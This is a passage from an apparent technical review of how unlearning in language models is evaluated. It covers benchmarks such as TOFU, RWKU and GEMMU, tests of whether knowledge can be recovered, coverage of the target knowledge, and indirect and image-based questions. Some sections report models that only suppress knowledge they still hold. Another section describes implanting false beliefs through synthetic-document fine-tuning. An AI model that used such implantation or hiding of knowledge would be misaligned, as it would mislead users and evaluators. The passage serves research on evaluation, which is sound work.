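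Refusal training gave a more extreme result, since models that learned to answer "I don't know" still completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly. Under gradient ascent, the gap between questions and completions grew with model size, so a question-based metric that looks adequate on a very small model may miss more on a larger one.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often countries appeared near their capitals and books near their authors, and compared groups whose typical frequencies differed by at least a factor of 100. The model forgot rare facts faster. Frequent real facts also tend to have more varied wording and more links to other facts, so the experiment on invented biographies is better evidence about frequency itself. That experiment doesn't fully isolate frequency either, because the repeated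 biographies used different sentence templates.

Varied wording is unlikely to explain the result, because it seems to make unlearning slightly easier. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or several paraphrases. In 44 of 48 comparisons, the models trained on paraphrases showed an equal or better trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 in one of the two measures on an extended version of TOFU.

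Links between facts had a clearer effect. Wu and colleagues also trained models on short biographies that combined a person's job, parents, spouse and children in one text, then tried to remove some of these facts and keep the others. Their selectivity measure is 0.5 when the targeted facts and the others disappear at the same rate, and most results were close to that. When they rewrote the biographies as separate sentences, one per fact, selectivity rose by 0.09 to 0.14.

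TOFU mostly avoids this difficulty because its forget set includes all 20 questions about each author to be forgotten. A request to remove King's medical history but keep his novels would be more like the woven biographies. The experiment also shows that entangled facts can be hard to separate even when a model learned them by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

Pretraining also spreads what a model learns about a fact over many updates, and according to *LMEnt* (2025), the model both learns and forgets facts along the way. No single update contains everything it learned about King. A developer who fine-tunes a model on TOFU, however, can save the weights before and after and subtract the difference.

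Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how models learn from artificial biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued before they learned facts about particular people. During the plateau, the models developed the internal connections that let them use a name to look up a fact. When the researchers replaced a new model's attention patterns with those of a model that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

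A model has presumably formed such connections well before it is fine-tuned on TOFU, so it mainly needs to store new entries. But Zucchet and colleagues also found that training on new people quickly corrupts what a model has stored about earlier ones. Fine-tuning therefore does more than add facts that can later be removed, and a model fine-tuned on TOFU may also differ from its predecessor in other knowledge.

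### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

In one of the earlier direct comparisons, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested five unlearning methods on 20 invented authors from TOFU and 20 celebrities that Llama 2 7B had learned about in pretraining, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. The paper concluded that fine-tuned entities are "more vulnerable" than pretrained ones.

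The vulnerability measured was damage to the model's knowledge of people it was supposed to remember. With three of the five methods, unlearning one invented author harmed the model's knowledge of other invented authors more than its knowledge of the real world. Unlearning a celebrity produced no such difference.

One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues built their retain set from real-world trivia questions, which would protect pretrained knowledge but not knowledge of the other invented authors. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a related experiment with the chat version of the model, gradient ascent without a retain set lowered the ROUGE score from 0.98 to 0.64 for other invented authors but only from 0.88 to 0.86 for general facts.

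Some of the damage was also suppression. After refusal training in the same experiment, the model's ROUGE score on questions about the other authors was 0.08, but it still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.72. It had probably learned to refuse questions that looked like TOFU's, regardless of the author.

Ma and colleagues point out that TOFU also has the advantage of giving the developer the exact text to be forgotten. For a real person, as on RWKU, the developer may have only what the model itself writes. When Ma and colleagues used model-written text as the forget set for TOFU's fictitious authors, the forget quality of NPO with retain training fell from 0.53 to 0.09. A method's result on TOFU can therefore depend on information that nobody would have about a real person such as King.

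Deeb and Roger looked at whether the knowledge had left the model. They defined removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

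Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they used a retraining test. They divided a set of independent facts into five parts, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Each part had 157 questions. Because the facts were independent, retraining could not teach the model the answers in the fifth part, though it could undo a general habit of hiding them. The recovery rate was

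accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The pretrained facts were the years of major 20th-century events and the answers to questions from MMLU and WMDP, with the overlapping WMDP questions removed. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

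This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%, recovering about 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on invented names and birth years, a dataset called Random Birthdays. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so the two methods seem to have removed nearly all the information. RMU's recovery rate remained high even on this dataset.

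A further experiment makes it less likely that retraining is simply worse at revealing fine-tuned facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the answers. The knowledge was still in the first half, so they knew the model had only suppressed it. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

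They tried only one fine-tuned set, Random Birthdays, which differs from the years of historical events in almost every respect discussed above. They suggested that fine-tuning may make relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and warned that tests on fine-tuned facts can overestimate how well unlearning works.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) made a similar comparison with the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-13B. The model had to unlearn either 50 fictional people it had learned in fine-tuning or 20 celebrities it already recognised from pretraining. The unlearning methods were NPO and gradient ascent, the latter with and without a penalty for diverging from the original model. Accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell in both cases. The model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell by at most about 10% after it unlearned the fictional people,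 but by more than 90% after it unlearned the celebrities.

The smaller number of celebrities should, if anything, have made that task easier. A difference in which weights were updated is harder to rule out. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the fictional people, but they do not mention it for the celebrities. This choice can change the result considerably. In one of their tests, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the part that connects images to it, and to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

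Removing fine-tuned facts sometimes damaged the model's general ability too. When the model unlearned the 50 fictional people in five batches of ten, it lost almost all of that ability by the end. A developer who receives deletion requests one after another could therefore see severe damage whether the model learned the facts in fine-tuning or in pretraining.

### Matched faces and landmarks

The GEMMU benchmark, which *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* introduced in October 2026, allows a closer comparison. It has 139 real concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits), 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey. The researchers taught the invented concepts to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They then compared real faces with invented faces and real landmarks with invented landmarks, using LoRA and the same unlearning settings for both.

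With NPO, scores on the invented concepts dropped sharply in both models within the first pass over the forget set, while scores on the real ones declined much more slowly. The average over eight methods showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, partly because some methods unlearned almost nothing and others ruined the model.

The team chose each method's settings for their performance on the real concepts, so this choice should not have favoured the invented ones. The concepts are still not fully matched, because a real landmark probably appeared in far more training documents than an invented one. The results for LoRA also may not hold for fine-tuning that changes all the weights. Even so, this comparison gives the best evidence of the four that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn.

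GEMMU also tests each concept on pictures and questions that the unlearning method did not train on, with five training examples and ten test examples per concept. In the published example, the model seemed better at both forgetting and retaining the intended concepts on the training examples than on the test examples. The gap was much larger for questions with pictures than for text-only questions. A method can evidently suppress a model's responses to particular photographs of Tokyo Tower while leaving the model able to recognise the tower from another angle.

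The ranking of methods depended on the settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. At 0.00005, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. The team therefore tuned each of nine methods separately. Two older methods, gradient difference and SCRUB, did well. SCRUB pushes a model's predictions away from those of the original on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. MANU, a newer method that removes selected neurons, had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark of invented people, but here it came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen.

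The published scores cover multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-form questions, with and without pictures. Averaging all six for the real concepts in the test set gives the following results, from 0 to 100:

| Model | LLaVA, concepts to forget | LLaVA, concepts to keep | Qwen, concepts to forget | Qwen, concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
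| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 7.6 | 61.2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 16.4 | 75.4 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 34.5 |

Gradient difference raised LLaVA's average score on the concepts it had to keep, which misleadingly suggests that the model's knowledge of them improved. The method trains on correct answers about those concepts, and the test questions cover the same facts in different words. Scores on free-form and fill-in-the-blank questions rose, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. GEMMU ranks methods by the difference between their average scores on the concepts to keep and the concepts to forget, so a method can rank higher by teaching the model facts about the concepts to keep as well as by making it forget the others.

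RMU's average also combines two very different results. On Qwen, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts to be forgotten from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question included a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question gave the name in text. The model had lost the connection between the picture and the name but retained nearly all its information about the named subject. An evaluation with only pictures would have shown almost perfect forgetting.

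### A lower bound on the cost of forgetting

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* also gives a mathematical argument that pretrained knowledge is harder to unlearn. Let θ₀ be the weights at the end of pretraining, and let a model's target score measure its knowledge of what it should forget. Forgetting succeeds if the target score falls to some threshold. The retention cost is how much lower an unlearned model scores than θ₀ on other knowledge.

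For fine-tuned facts, a cost of zero is possible because the developer can return to θ₀, which never had the facts. For pretrained facts, θ₀ already has the knowledge, and its target score has to fall by some amount γ. The weights must therefore move. The argument makes three assumptions about a move of length d, as long as the model stays close enough to θ₀:

1. The target score changes by at most Kd, for some constant K.
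2. The retained score rises with a slope of at most ε at θ₀, so a straight-line estimate predicts a gain of at most εd.
3. The retained score ends up at least μd²/2 below that straight-line estimate, whichever way the weights move, for some positive constant μ.

By the first assumption, the target score can fall by γ only if d is at least γ/K. The other two imply that

retention cost ≥ μd²/2 − εd = d(μd/2 − ε).

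If ε is less than μγ/(2K), the expression in brackets is positive for every d that is large enough to achieve the forgetting. The smallest such d is γ/K, which gives

retention cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K > 0.

For example, if μ = 2, K = 1, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the weights must move by at least 0.5. The quadratic penalty is then at least 0.25 and the possible gain at most 0.05, so the retained score must fall by at least 0.20. With K = 2, a move of 0.25 might be enough, and the guaranteed drop would be only about 0.04. With K = 1 and μ = 0.2, the condition on ε fails and the argument doesn't guarantee any drop. Nobody has measured these constants for a real model.

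The derivation is correct, but it explains little about the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. The first part works because a model without the facts, θ₀, exists and the developer can return to it. It measures lost performance relative to θ₀, which also lacks any other facts the developer taught in the same run. On TOFU, returning to θ₀ would erase the 180 authors the model is supposed to remember along with the 20 it should forget, so this solution fails the task despite having no measured loss of performance.

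The third assumption in the second part already contains almost all of the conclusion. Under this assumption, every change to the weights harms other knowledge, at a rate that grows with distance. The researchers use it to formalize the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge. They acknowledge that it is "a strong assumption" and that the result is conditional. A model with billions of weights might well have directions in which the weights can move without much effect on retained knowledge.

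The proof does not refer to pretraining. If the same three assumptions held around a fine-tuned model, the proof would show that removing fine-tuned facts also degrades performance relative to that model. The difference between the two parts comes from the choice of starting point and the assumptions about it, so an explanation would have to establish both.

GEMMU's own results also show how the second assumption can fail. On Qwen, SCRUB lowered the average score on the concepts to forget from 73.0 to 16.4 and raised the average on the concepts to keep from 71.5 to 75.4. The original model was evidently not close to its best possible score on the concepts to keep. This does not refute a general trade-off, because SCRUB may have damaged knowledge outside both sets.

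### An easier task and a less accurate metric

All four comparisons suggest that unlearning works better, or does less harm, on fine-tuned facts than on pretrained ones. They do not show that metrics are less accurate for pretrained facts, because the metrics could be equally accurate for both even if unlearning itself works differently.

Task difficulty still affects how much we can learn from testing a metric. For example, a metric might correctly classify unlearned models when the knowledge is openly present or truly gone, but misclassify every model that merely suppresses it. Its error rate would then equal the share of models that suppress the facts, which might be 10% on TOFU and 90% on RWKU. A team that tested the metric only on TOFU could easily conclude that it works.

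Deeb and Roger's experiment used the same unlearning method, gradient difference, and the same accuracy metric on both kinds of fact. Low accuracy was a good sign that knowledge of the Random Birthdays had gone, because retraining barely brought it back, but a poor sign for historical dates, because retraining restored most of that knowledge. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that a metric can be valid for one kind of fact and fail on the other, although it comes from a single fine-tuned set.

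The low score after RMU was misleading for both kinds of fact, so tests on fine-tuned facts can expose some weak metrics. The meta-evaluations on TOFU exposed such metrics when compression or brief retraining revealed knowledge that a metric had missed. They mainly lack models that store a fact as firmly as one from pretraining but have learned to hide it. The model with the frozen layers comes closer to filling this gap, since its designers knew where the knowledge was. Krishnan and colleagues' refusal-trained models also come closer, because they learned the facts from scratch and could still complete nearly all the biographies.

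### Invented facts that a model holds firmly

Invented facts make it easier than real ones to train a clean retain model with little compute and to be confident that the facts did not leak in from elsewhere. Deeb and Roger confirmed the latter for their invented birthdays by showing that a model not trained on them did little better than chance. Pretraining on wholly synthetic text, or on a corpus with one subject filtered out, would offer similar control for facts learned in pretraining, but would take much more compute.

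A cheaper option is to make fine-tuned facts more like pretrained ones. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of implanting false facts in models. The most successful was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes many varied documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treat the false fact as true, and another model is trained on them. The study used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, whereas TOFU has 20 question-answer pairs for each author.

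Researchers tested how deeply a model held a fact by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for true statements. In one case, they taught Llama 3.3 70B that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then had the model write software for a smart oven and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, to see whether the wrong temperature affected its answers.

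For most kinds of fact, models trained on synthetic documents used the false facts in such tasks. They mostly kept to these facts even when told in a prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. System prompts could also make a model use a false fact, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. An important reason the training worked was that the documents were varied.

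The plausibility of the taught fact also mattered. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. Two reasonable tests of a model's knowledge therefore give opposite results for such a fact.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal states. These caught most false facts, but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ends and three of the five plausible false events set before it. TOFU's fictional writers resemble the later events in that nothing in the training data contradicts them, so a developer could probably implant facts about them just as deeply. The experiments measured how firmly models held the implanted facts but did not test how hard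 they were to remove, so they don't show whether TOFU's facts would then be as hard to unlearn as real ones.

Implanting facts can have side effects that would interfere with a test of a metric. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that mention invented companies and products. The models then became more likely to treat unrelated fictional people and companies as real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being a real person rose from 1% to 55%. After the training, it also gave a 53% probability to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, being real.

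Nutter and colleagues reduced the problem by training on the documents before the model had learned to act as an assistant. They then added the resulting weight change to the finished assistant, and they call this procedure grafting. The grafted model's figures for Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation were 25% and 18%. It accepted the target companies and products as real about as readily as the model trained in the usual way, though some of the behaviours the documents were meant to teach were weaker.

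Because of these side effects, the models in a meta-evaluation that have the target facts may also differ in other ways from those that lack them. A metric could then separate the two groups by detecting the general effects of the extra training. Dorna and colleagues partly guarded against this by also fine-tuning the models that lacked the target facts. A team that implanted facts with thousands of documents would need comparison models trained on just as many documents about something else.

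## Forgetting the test questions and forgetting the subject

Evaluators can test a model only with questions somebody has written, but people who want it to forget a person or a field usually want all its knowledge of that subject removed. Coverage is the share of that knowledge that a set of texts or questions represents. If the forget set (the texts chosen for the model to unlearn) has low coverage, some of the knowledge can remain in the model, and test questions with low coverage can fail to detect it.

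### One invented author and one real one

One of the fictional authors in TOFU is Hina Ameen, who was born in Karachi and wrote a book called *Granite Glossary*. A model can learn about her only from 20 question-answer pairs, and the test uses the same 20 questions. If the model has truly lost all 20 answers, it retains no information about her.

Now suppose another model fails 20 questions about Stephen King. If those questions cover a share c of the facts it knew about him, it may still know any share of the facts from 0 to 1 − c. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated what models know about such people by questioning a model about each person, then about the people, books and places it had mentioned, and turning the answers into a graph. The graphs averaged 143 entries for RWKU's famous people and 36 for the authors in TOFU. If each of the 20 questions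 about King covered a different one of 143 entries, c would be 14%, and the model could still know the other 86%.

Even a graph like this is incomplete. On TOFU, where the full list of facts is available, the procedure found the facts behind only 66% of the questions. On RWKU it found 78%, but RWKU's questions are only a selection.

A random sample would support a stronger conclusion. If an evaluator drew the 20 questions at random from everything the model had known about King, and the model failed them all, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the model still knew less than 14% of those facts, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. But nobody has a complete list to sample from. Question writers tend to choose well-known facts, and developers probably choose many of the same facts for the forget set, so the tested facts may be the ones that unlearning affected most.

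Coverage also affects unlearning. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes a method that normally requires the forget set to cover at least 90% of the target knowledge. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, the model forgot less, while its knowledge of related subjects stayed fairly stable. Lower coverage may also be why Ma and colleagues got worse results from model-written forget sets.

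Adding more text to be safe can backfire. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), researchers used gradient ascent on requests that mixed facts the model had memorised with facts it had never seen. To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the error on the retain set by

η⟨g_known, g_retain⟩ + η⟨g_unseen, g_retain⟩.

Each g is a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the error on that data fastest, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. The second term was far larger than the first, so the unseen facts caused most of the damage. The proposed explanation is that the gradient for a memorised fact concentrates on that fact, while the gradient for an unseen fact has no such target and overlaps with general knowledge. The ideal forget set for King would therefore contain everything the model knows about him and nothing else, which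 again requires a complete list.

### Text related to the forget set

*The Erasure Illusion*, from December 2025, tests metrics on text outside the forget set that a model could have learned from it. In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make the model unlearn one novel. They scored that novel's fan fiction with a membership inference attack. Sentences further from the novel in the model's internal representation appeared less forgotten.

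They considered this a fault in the metric, since the fan fiction draws on the novel. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, and nobody had made it unlearn that, so the attack's result may have been correct.

For the main experiment, they generated the related text automatically:

1. They trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set.
2. They had the original model continue sentences from the forget set, then rephrased the results repeatedly. The rephrasing favoured wording that the copy found likely and moved the sentences away from the forget set in the model's internal representation.
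3. They kept a sentence only if the copy gave it a clearly higher probability than the original model did, if it was reasonably fluent, and if it was at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbours in the forget set as sentences in that set usually are.

Each of these second datasets had 100 sentences. The distance is in the model's internal representation and only partly in the wording. When the researchers grouped sentences by vocabulary, 87% of the new sentences fell into the forget set's five largest topics.

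They applied this to three models, three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology papers), two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and seven metrics, which makes 126 comparisons. They called a metric inconsistent if

|average on second dataset − average on forget set| / pooled standard deviation > 0.5,

where the pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the two datasets. By this criterion, 77 comparisons, or 61.1%, were inconsistent. In most of these, the second dataset appeared less forgotten than the forget set, but in nine it appeared more forgotten.

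| Forget set | Comparisons | Second dataset appears less forgotten | Second dataset appears more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 42 | 15 | 7 |

Half a standard deviation is a modest difference. If the scores are normally distributed, a random sentence from the second dataset would score higher than a random one from the forget set 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The criterion also doesn't take into account the threshold for classifying text as forgotten. Suppose the average score is 0.10 for the forget set, 0.16 for the second dataset and 0.80 for retained text, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The metric would count as inconsistent, even though any sensible threshold would classify both datasets as forgotten. The results for the novel are harder to dismiss, because 31 of the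 42 differences were larger than one standard deviation.

The 61.1% figure also depends on how difficult the researchers made the test, so it is not an error rate for ordinary related text. When they reduced the required distance for Llama 3 from 1.5 times the usual distance to the usual distance, the differences generally fell below one standard deviation and some almost disappeared.

A more serious problem is that the experiments include no retain model. The second dataset consists of fluent sentences written by a language model, and language models often find such text more predictable than a novelist's prose. A model that had never seen the novel might therefore show a similar difference. The researchers could have checked this for the novel by fine-tuning another copy of the base model with the novel left out.

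An obvious objection to this approach is that nobody asked the model to forget the second dataset. The researchers reply that a model learns more from a novel than its exact sentences, and that people who invoke copyright or safety often want to remove what the model learned from the text. They accept the objection when the aim is to delete exact records, such as personal data. The distinction is sensible, but their dataset doesn't fit the broader aim perfectly either. A sentence can qualify for the dataset because training on the forget set made it more probable, and training on a fantasy novel could have that effect on a sentence that shares only the novel's style.

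The researchers also consider whether the unlearning methods are to blame. They argue that a good metric should report the worst result across the forget set and related text. But if a metric gives a low score to sentences the model has forgotten and a high score to related sentences it still knows, both scores are correct. The evaluator erred by testing only the forget set, and a better formula would not correct that.

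### Questions about two subjects at once

TOFU asks about one author at a time, so a method can succeed by recognising which authors to refuse to discuss. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) joined the questions in pairs. One pair asked for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget) and the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember). A retain model got the first wrong and the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either, and a method that first classifies each question as one to forget or one to keep let the model answer both. Both methods had given usable answers to retain-set questions asked alone.

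Thaker and colleagues also showed that a simple filter could solve TOFU without changing the model. All but one of the question-answer pairs contain the author's full name. A filter that looked for the forgotten names and replaced the response with an apology blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and none of the others. The 20 questions cover all the facts about Ameen but not the ways someone might refer to her without using her name.

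In a further test, they replaced one wrong option in each ordinary multiple-choice question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget set. The change should not have made the questions harder, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After RMU, however, accuracy fell by 28%, apparently because RMU had made the model react to the term.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a benchmark called BLUR, with questions based on TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Harry Potter. Inserting a wider range of terms into the wrong options cut RMU's accuracy from 61% to 50% but hardly affected gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, so the weakness is specific to some methods.

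For joined questions, the metric was how much of the original model's answer to the retained question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, this overlap was 0.31 for the retained question alone and 0.14 when it was combined with a question about Harry Potter. On RWKU, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of this drop may come from the format, since a model answering two questions may answer each more briefly. The published results don't give the corresponding drop for the original model, so it is hard to tell how much unlearning contributed.

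Some realistic questions belong in both the set to forget and the set to keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that is supposed to have forgotten how to make biological weapons and is asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. A benchmark that assigns every question to only one of the two sets cannot classify this question well.

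### Indirect questions

Shah and colleagues used their graphs to write questions that reach a fact in several steps. A one-step question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and a two-step version asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. They tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with these average accuracies:

| Steps | RWKU, before unlearning | RWKU, after | TOFU, before unlearning | TOFU, after |
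|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.1% | 92.8% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 33.7% |

The original model was less accurate on the longer questions, so the contrast is larger than it first appears. On RWKU, the unlearned models kept 20% of the original model's accuracy on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions. Replacing names with aliases in the two-step questions had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy by another 2.4 percentage points.

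The pattern on TOFU is almost the same, even though the benchmark covers every fact about the authors it describes. The questions must therefore cover the ways of reaching the facts as well as the facts themselves. Without results from a retain model, though, we can't tell how many of these answers a model could have guessed.

The methods' ranking changed much less than their scores. It correlated at 0.87 with the ranking by RWKU's own forget score and at 0.79 with the ranking by TOFU's forget quality. Direct questions are therefore quite useful for comparing methods, but a pass mark based on them would be too lenient for indirect questions.

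Shah and colleagues suggest that indirect questions use different parts of the model. They translated the internal states at each layer into words to see where the model identified each name. For the direct question, it identified King mostly in the middle layers. For the two-step question, it identified *The Shining* in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, the route used for the two-step question might survive. They call this a candidate explanation. The evidence is indirect because it shows where the original model processes the names, but not which route an unlearned model still uses.

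*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference between direct and indirect questions. Its benchmark, SUITE, has 25 facts for each of four real topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. An indirect one asks the same about "the disaster of January 1986", and a reverse one asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. Each question has 15 variants, and the model counts as knowing a fact if it reveals the answer to any of them.

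After RMU, a small Llama model retained 4% of the Challenger facts when tested with direct questions, 80% when indirect questions were included, and 100% when tested with reverse questions alone. The last figure may be too high because all 25 reverse questions point to the same event. A model that kept a few strong associations with Challenger could answer many of them without retaining each fact separately.

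The forget set mattered as much as the method. When Peleg and colleagues trained a model with NPO on an earlier dataset, it revealed 96% of the facts in response to at least one question. When they used SUITE's training questions, which include reverse ones, the share fell to 12%. With RMU, the model revealed 100% of the facts whichever dataset they used.

They also object to benchmarks that use a model-built graph to decide which facts to forget, because facts can be wrongly marked as ones to forget or keep. The same concern applies to Shah and colleagues, who asked the model being tested which connections were relevant to the target. Their approach also depends on the model's ability to describe what it has learned, which they acknowledge is difficult for specialist knowledge like WMDP's.

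### From text to pictures

With a model that accepts images, someone can ask about Taylor Swift by showing a photograph instead of giving her name. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgetting carries over between names and pictures. They used 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models already recognised from both. They trained the models to forget facts about these subjects, using either text alone or text with pictures. They then asked about each fact in two otherwise identical questions, one naming the subject and the other showing it. As in GEMMU's held-out tests, the pictures were not the ones used for unlearning.

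These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B after NPO training that updated all the weights:

| Unlearning data | Questions with a name | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning from text removed 41% of the model's original accuracy on questions that named a person, but only 14% on questions that showed the person's picture, a gap of 27 percentage points. Across four methods, each with two types of training, the average gap was 21.2 points after text-only unlearning and 12.2 points after unlearning with pictures. In one example, the model said it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her, but answered "West Reading" when the question showed her picture.

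Results on the named questions also support the findings on indirect questions. After text-only NPO, accuracy fell by 41% on direct questions, 32% on reworded ones and 24% on two-step ones.

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had found that forgetting carries over fairly evenly if developers unlearn a fact in the form the model learned it in, and unevenly otherwise. A model presumably learned Swift's birthplace mostly from text, so by this rule text-only unlearning should also have worked on pictures, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not. The rule may not hold for knowledge from pretraining, or the models may have learned more from captioned pictures than expected. In either case, a good score on a text-only benchmark such as TOFU or RWKU is weak evidence of forgetting in a model that also accepts images.

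### Deleting data and removing a subject

Whether a correct answer to an indirect question counts as a failure depends on what the developer has to remove. If the developer only has to remove King's novels, the model can name King as the creator of Jack Torrance without failing, because that fact also appears in reviews. If the developer has to remove everything about King, the same answer is a failure.

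| | Deleting specified data | Removing a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fixed list of texts or records | Everything the model knows or can work out about the subject |
| Standard | A retain model | A model that does not reveal the knowledge, however someone asks |
| Suitable metrics | Forget quality, FADE, privacy leakage, Unlearning Depth Score | The worst result over direct, reworded, reverse, multi-step and picture questions; tests of recoverability |
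| Main difficulty | A retain model rarely exists for pretrained knowledge | No list of facts or questions is complete |

Membership inference attacks also suit deletion, but a low result is little evidence about fan fiction, a film adaptation or a multi-step question.

Some newer metrics are designed for removing a subject. *GONE* (2026) measures how consistently a model can still answer paraphrased, reversed and multi-step questions around a deleted fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for chains of other facts from which someone could rebuild the deleted one, and gives each chain P the confidence of its weakest fact t:

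C(P) = min C(t).

Suppose the deleted fact is that King created Jack Torrance. If the model has a confidence of 0.9 that Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* and 0.2 that King wrote it, the chain from these two facts to the deleted one has a confidence of 0.2. Breaking the chain requires removing at least one of the two facts from the model, even though somebody may want to keep both.

Tests of retained knowledge therefore need to include facts close to the target. On SUITE, the original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster. Four of the six unlearning methods reduced this to 0% when they used the earlier training dataset. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports similar damage to performance on harmless biology questions close to WMDP's, which general exams failed to detect.

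Tests of whether knowledge can be recovered are useful both for deletion and for removing a subject. Hu and colleagues retrained unlearned models on harmless text that did not contain the answers, and the models tended to recover more knowledge when the text was more closely related to the forgotten subject. For deletion, the evaluator should compare the result with a retain model after the same retraining, as Dorna and colleagues did. An evaluator who wants to know whether a subject has been removed needs to check whether the knowledge becomes available again, regardless of what a retain model would do. In both cases, the evaluator can detect the return of only those facts that the test questions cover.

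## Do benchmarks of the same thing agree?

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Evaluators can check this without a retain model, so it is one of the few ways to test a metric on knowledge from pretraining. The result is hard to interpret, though, because two benchmarks may agree only because they share a flaw. Disagreement can

come from measuring different things, from noisy scores, or from a different choice of judge or settings.

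### Comparing two rankings

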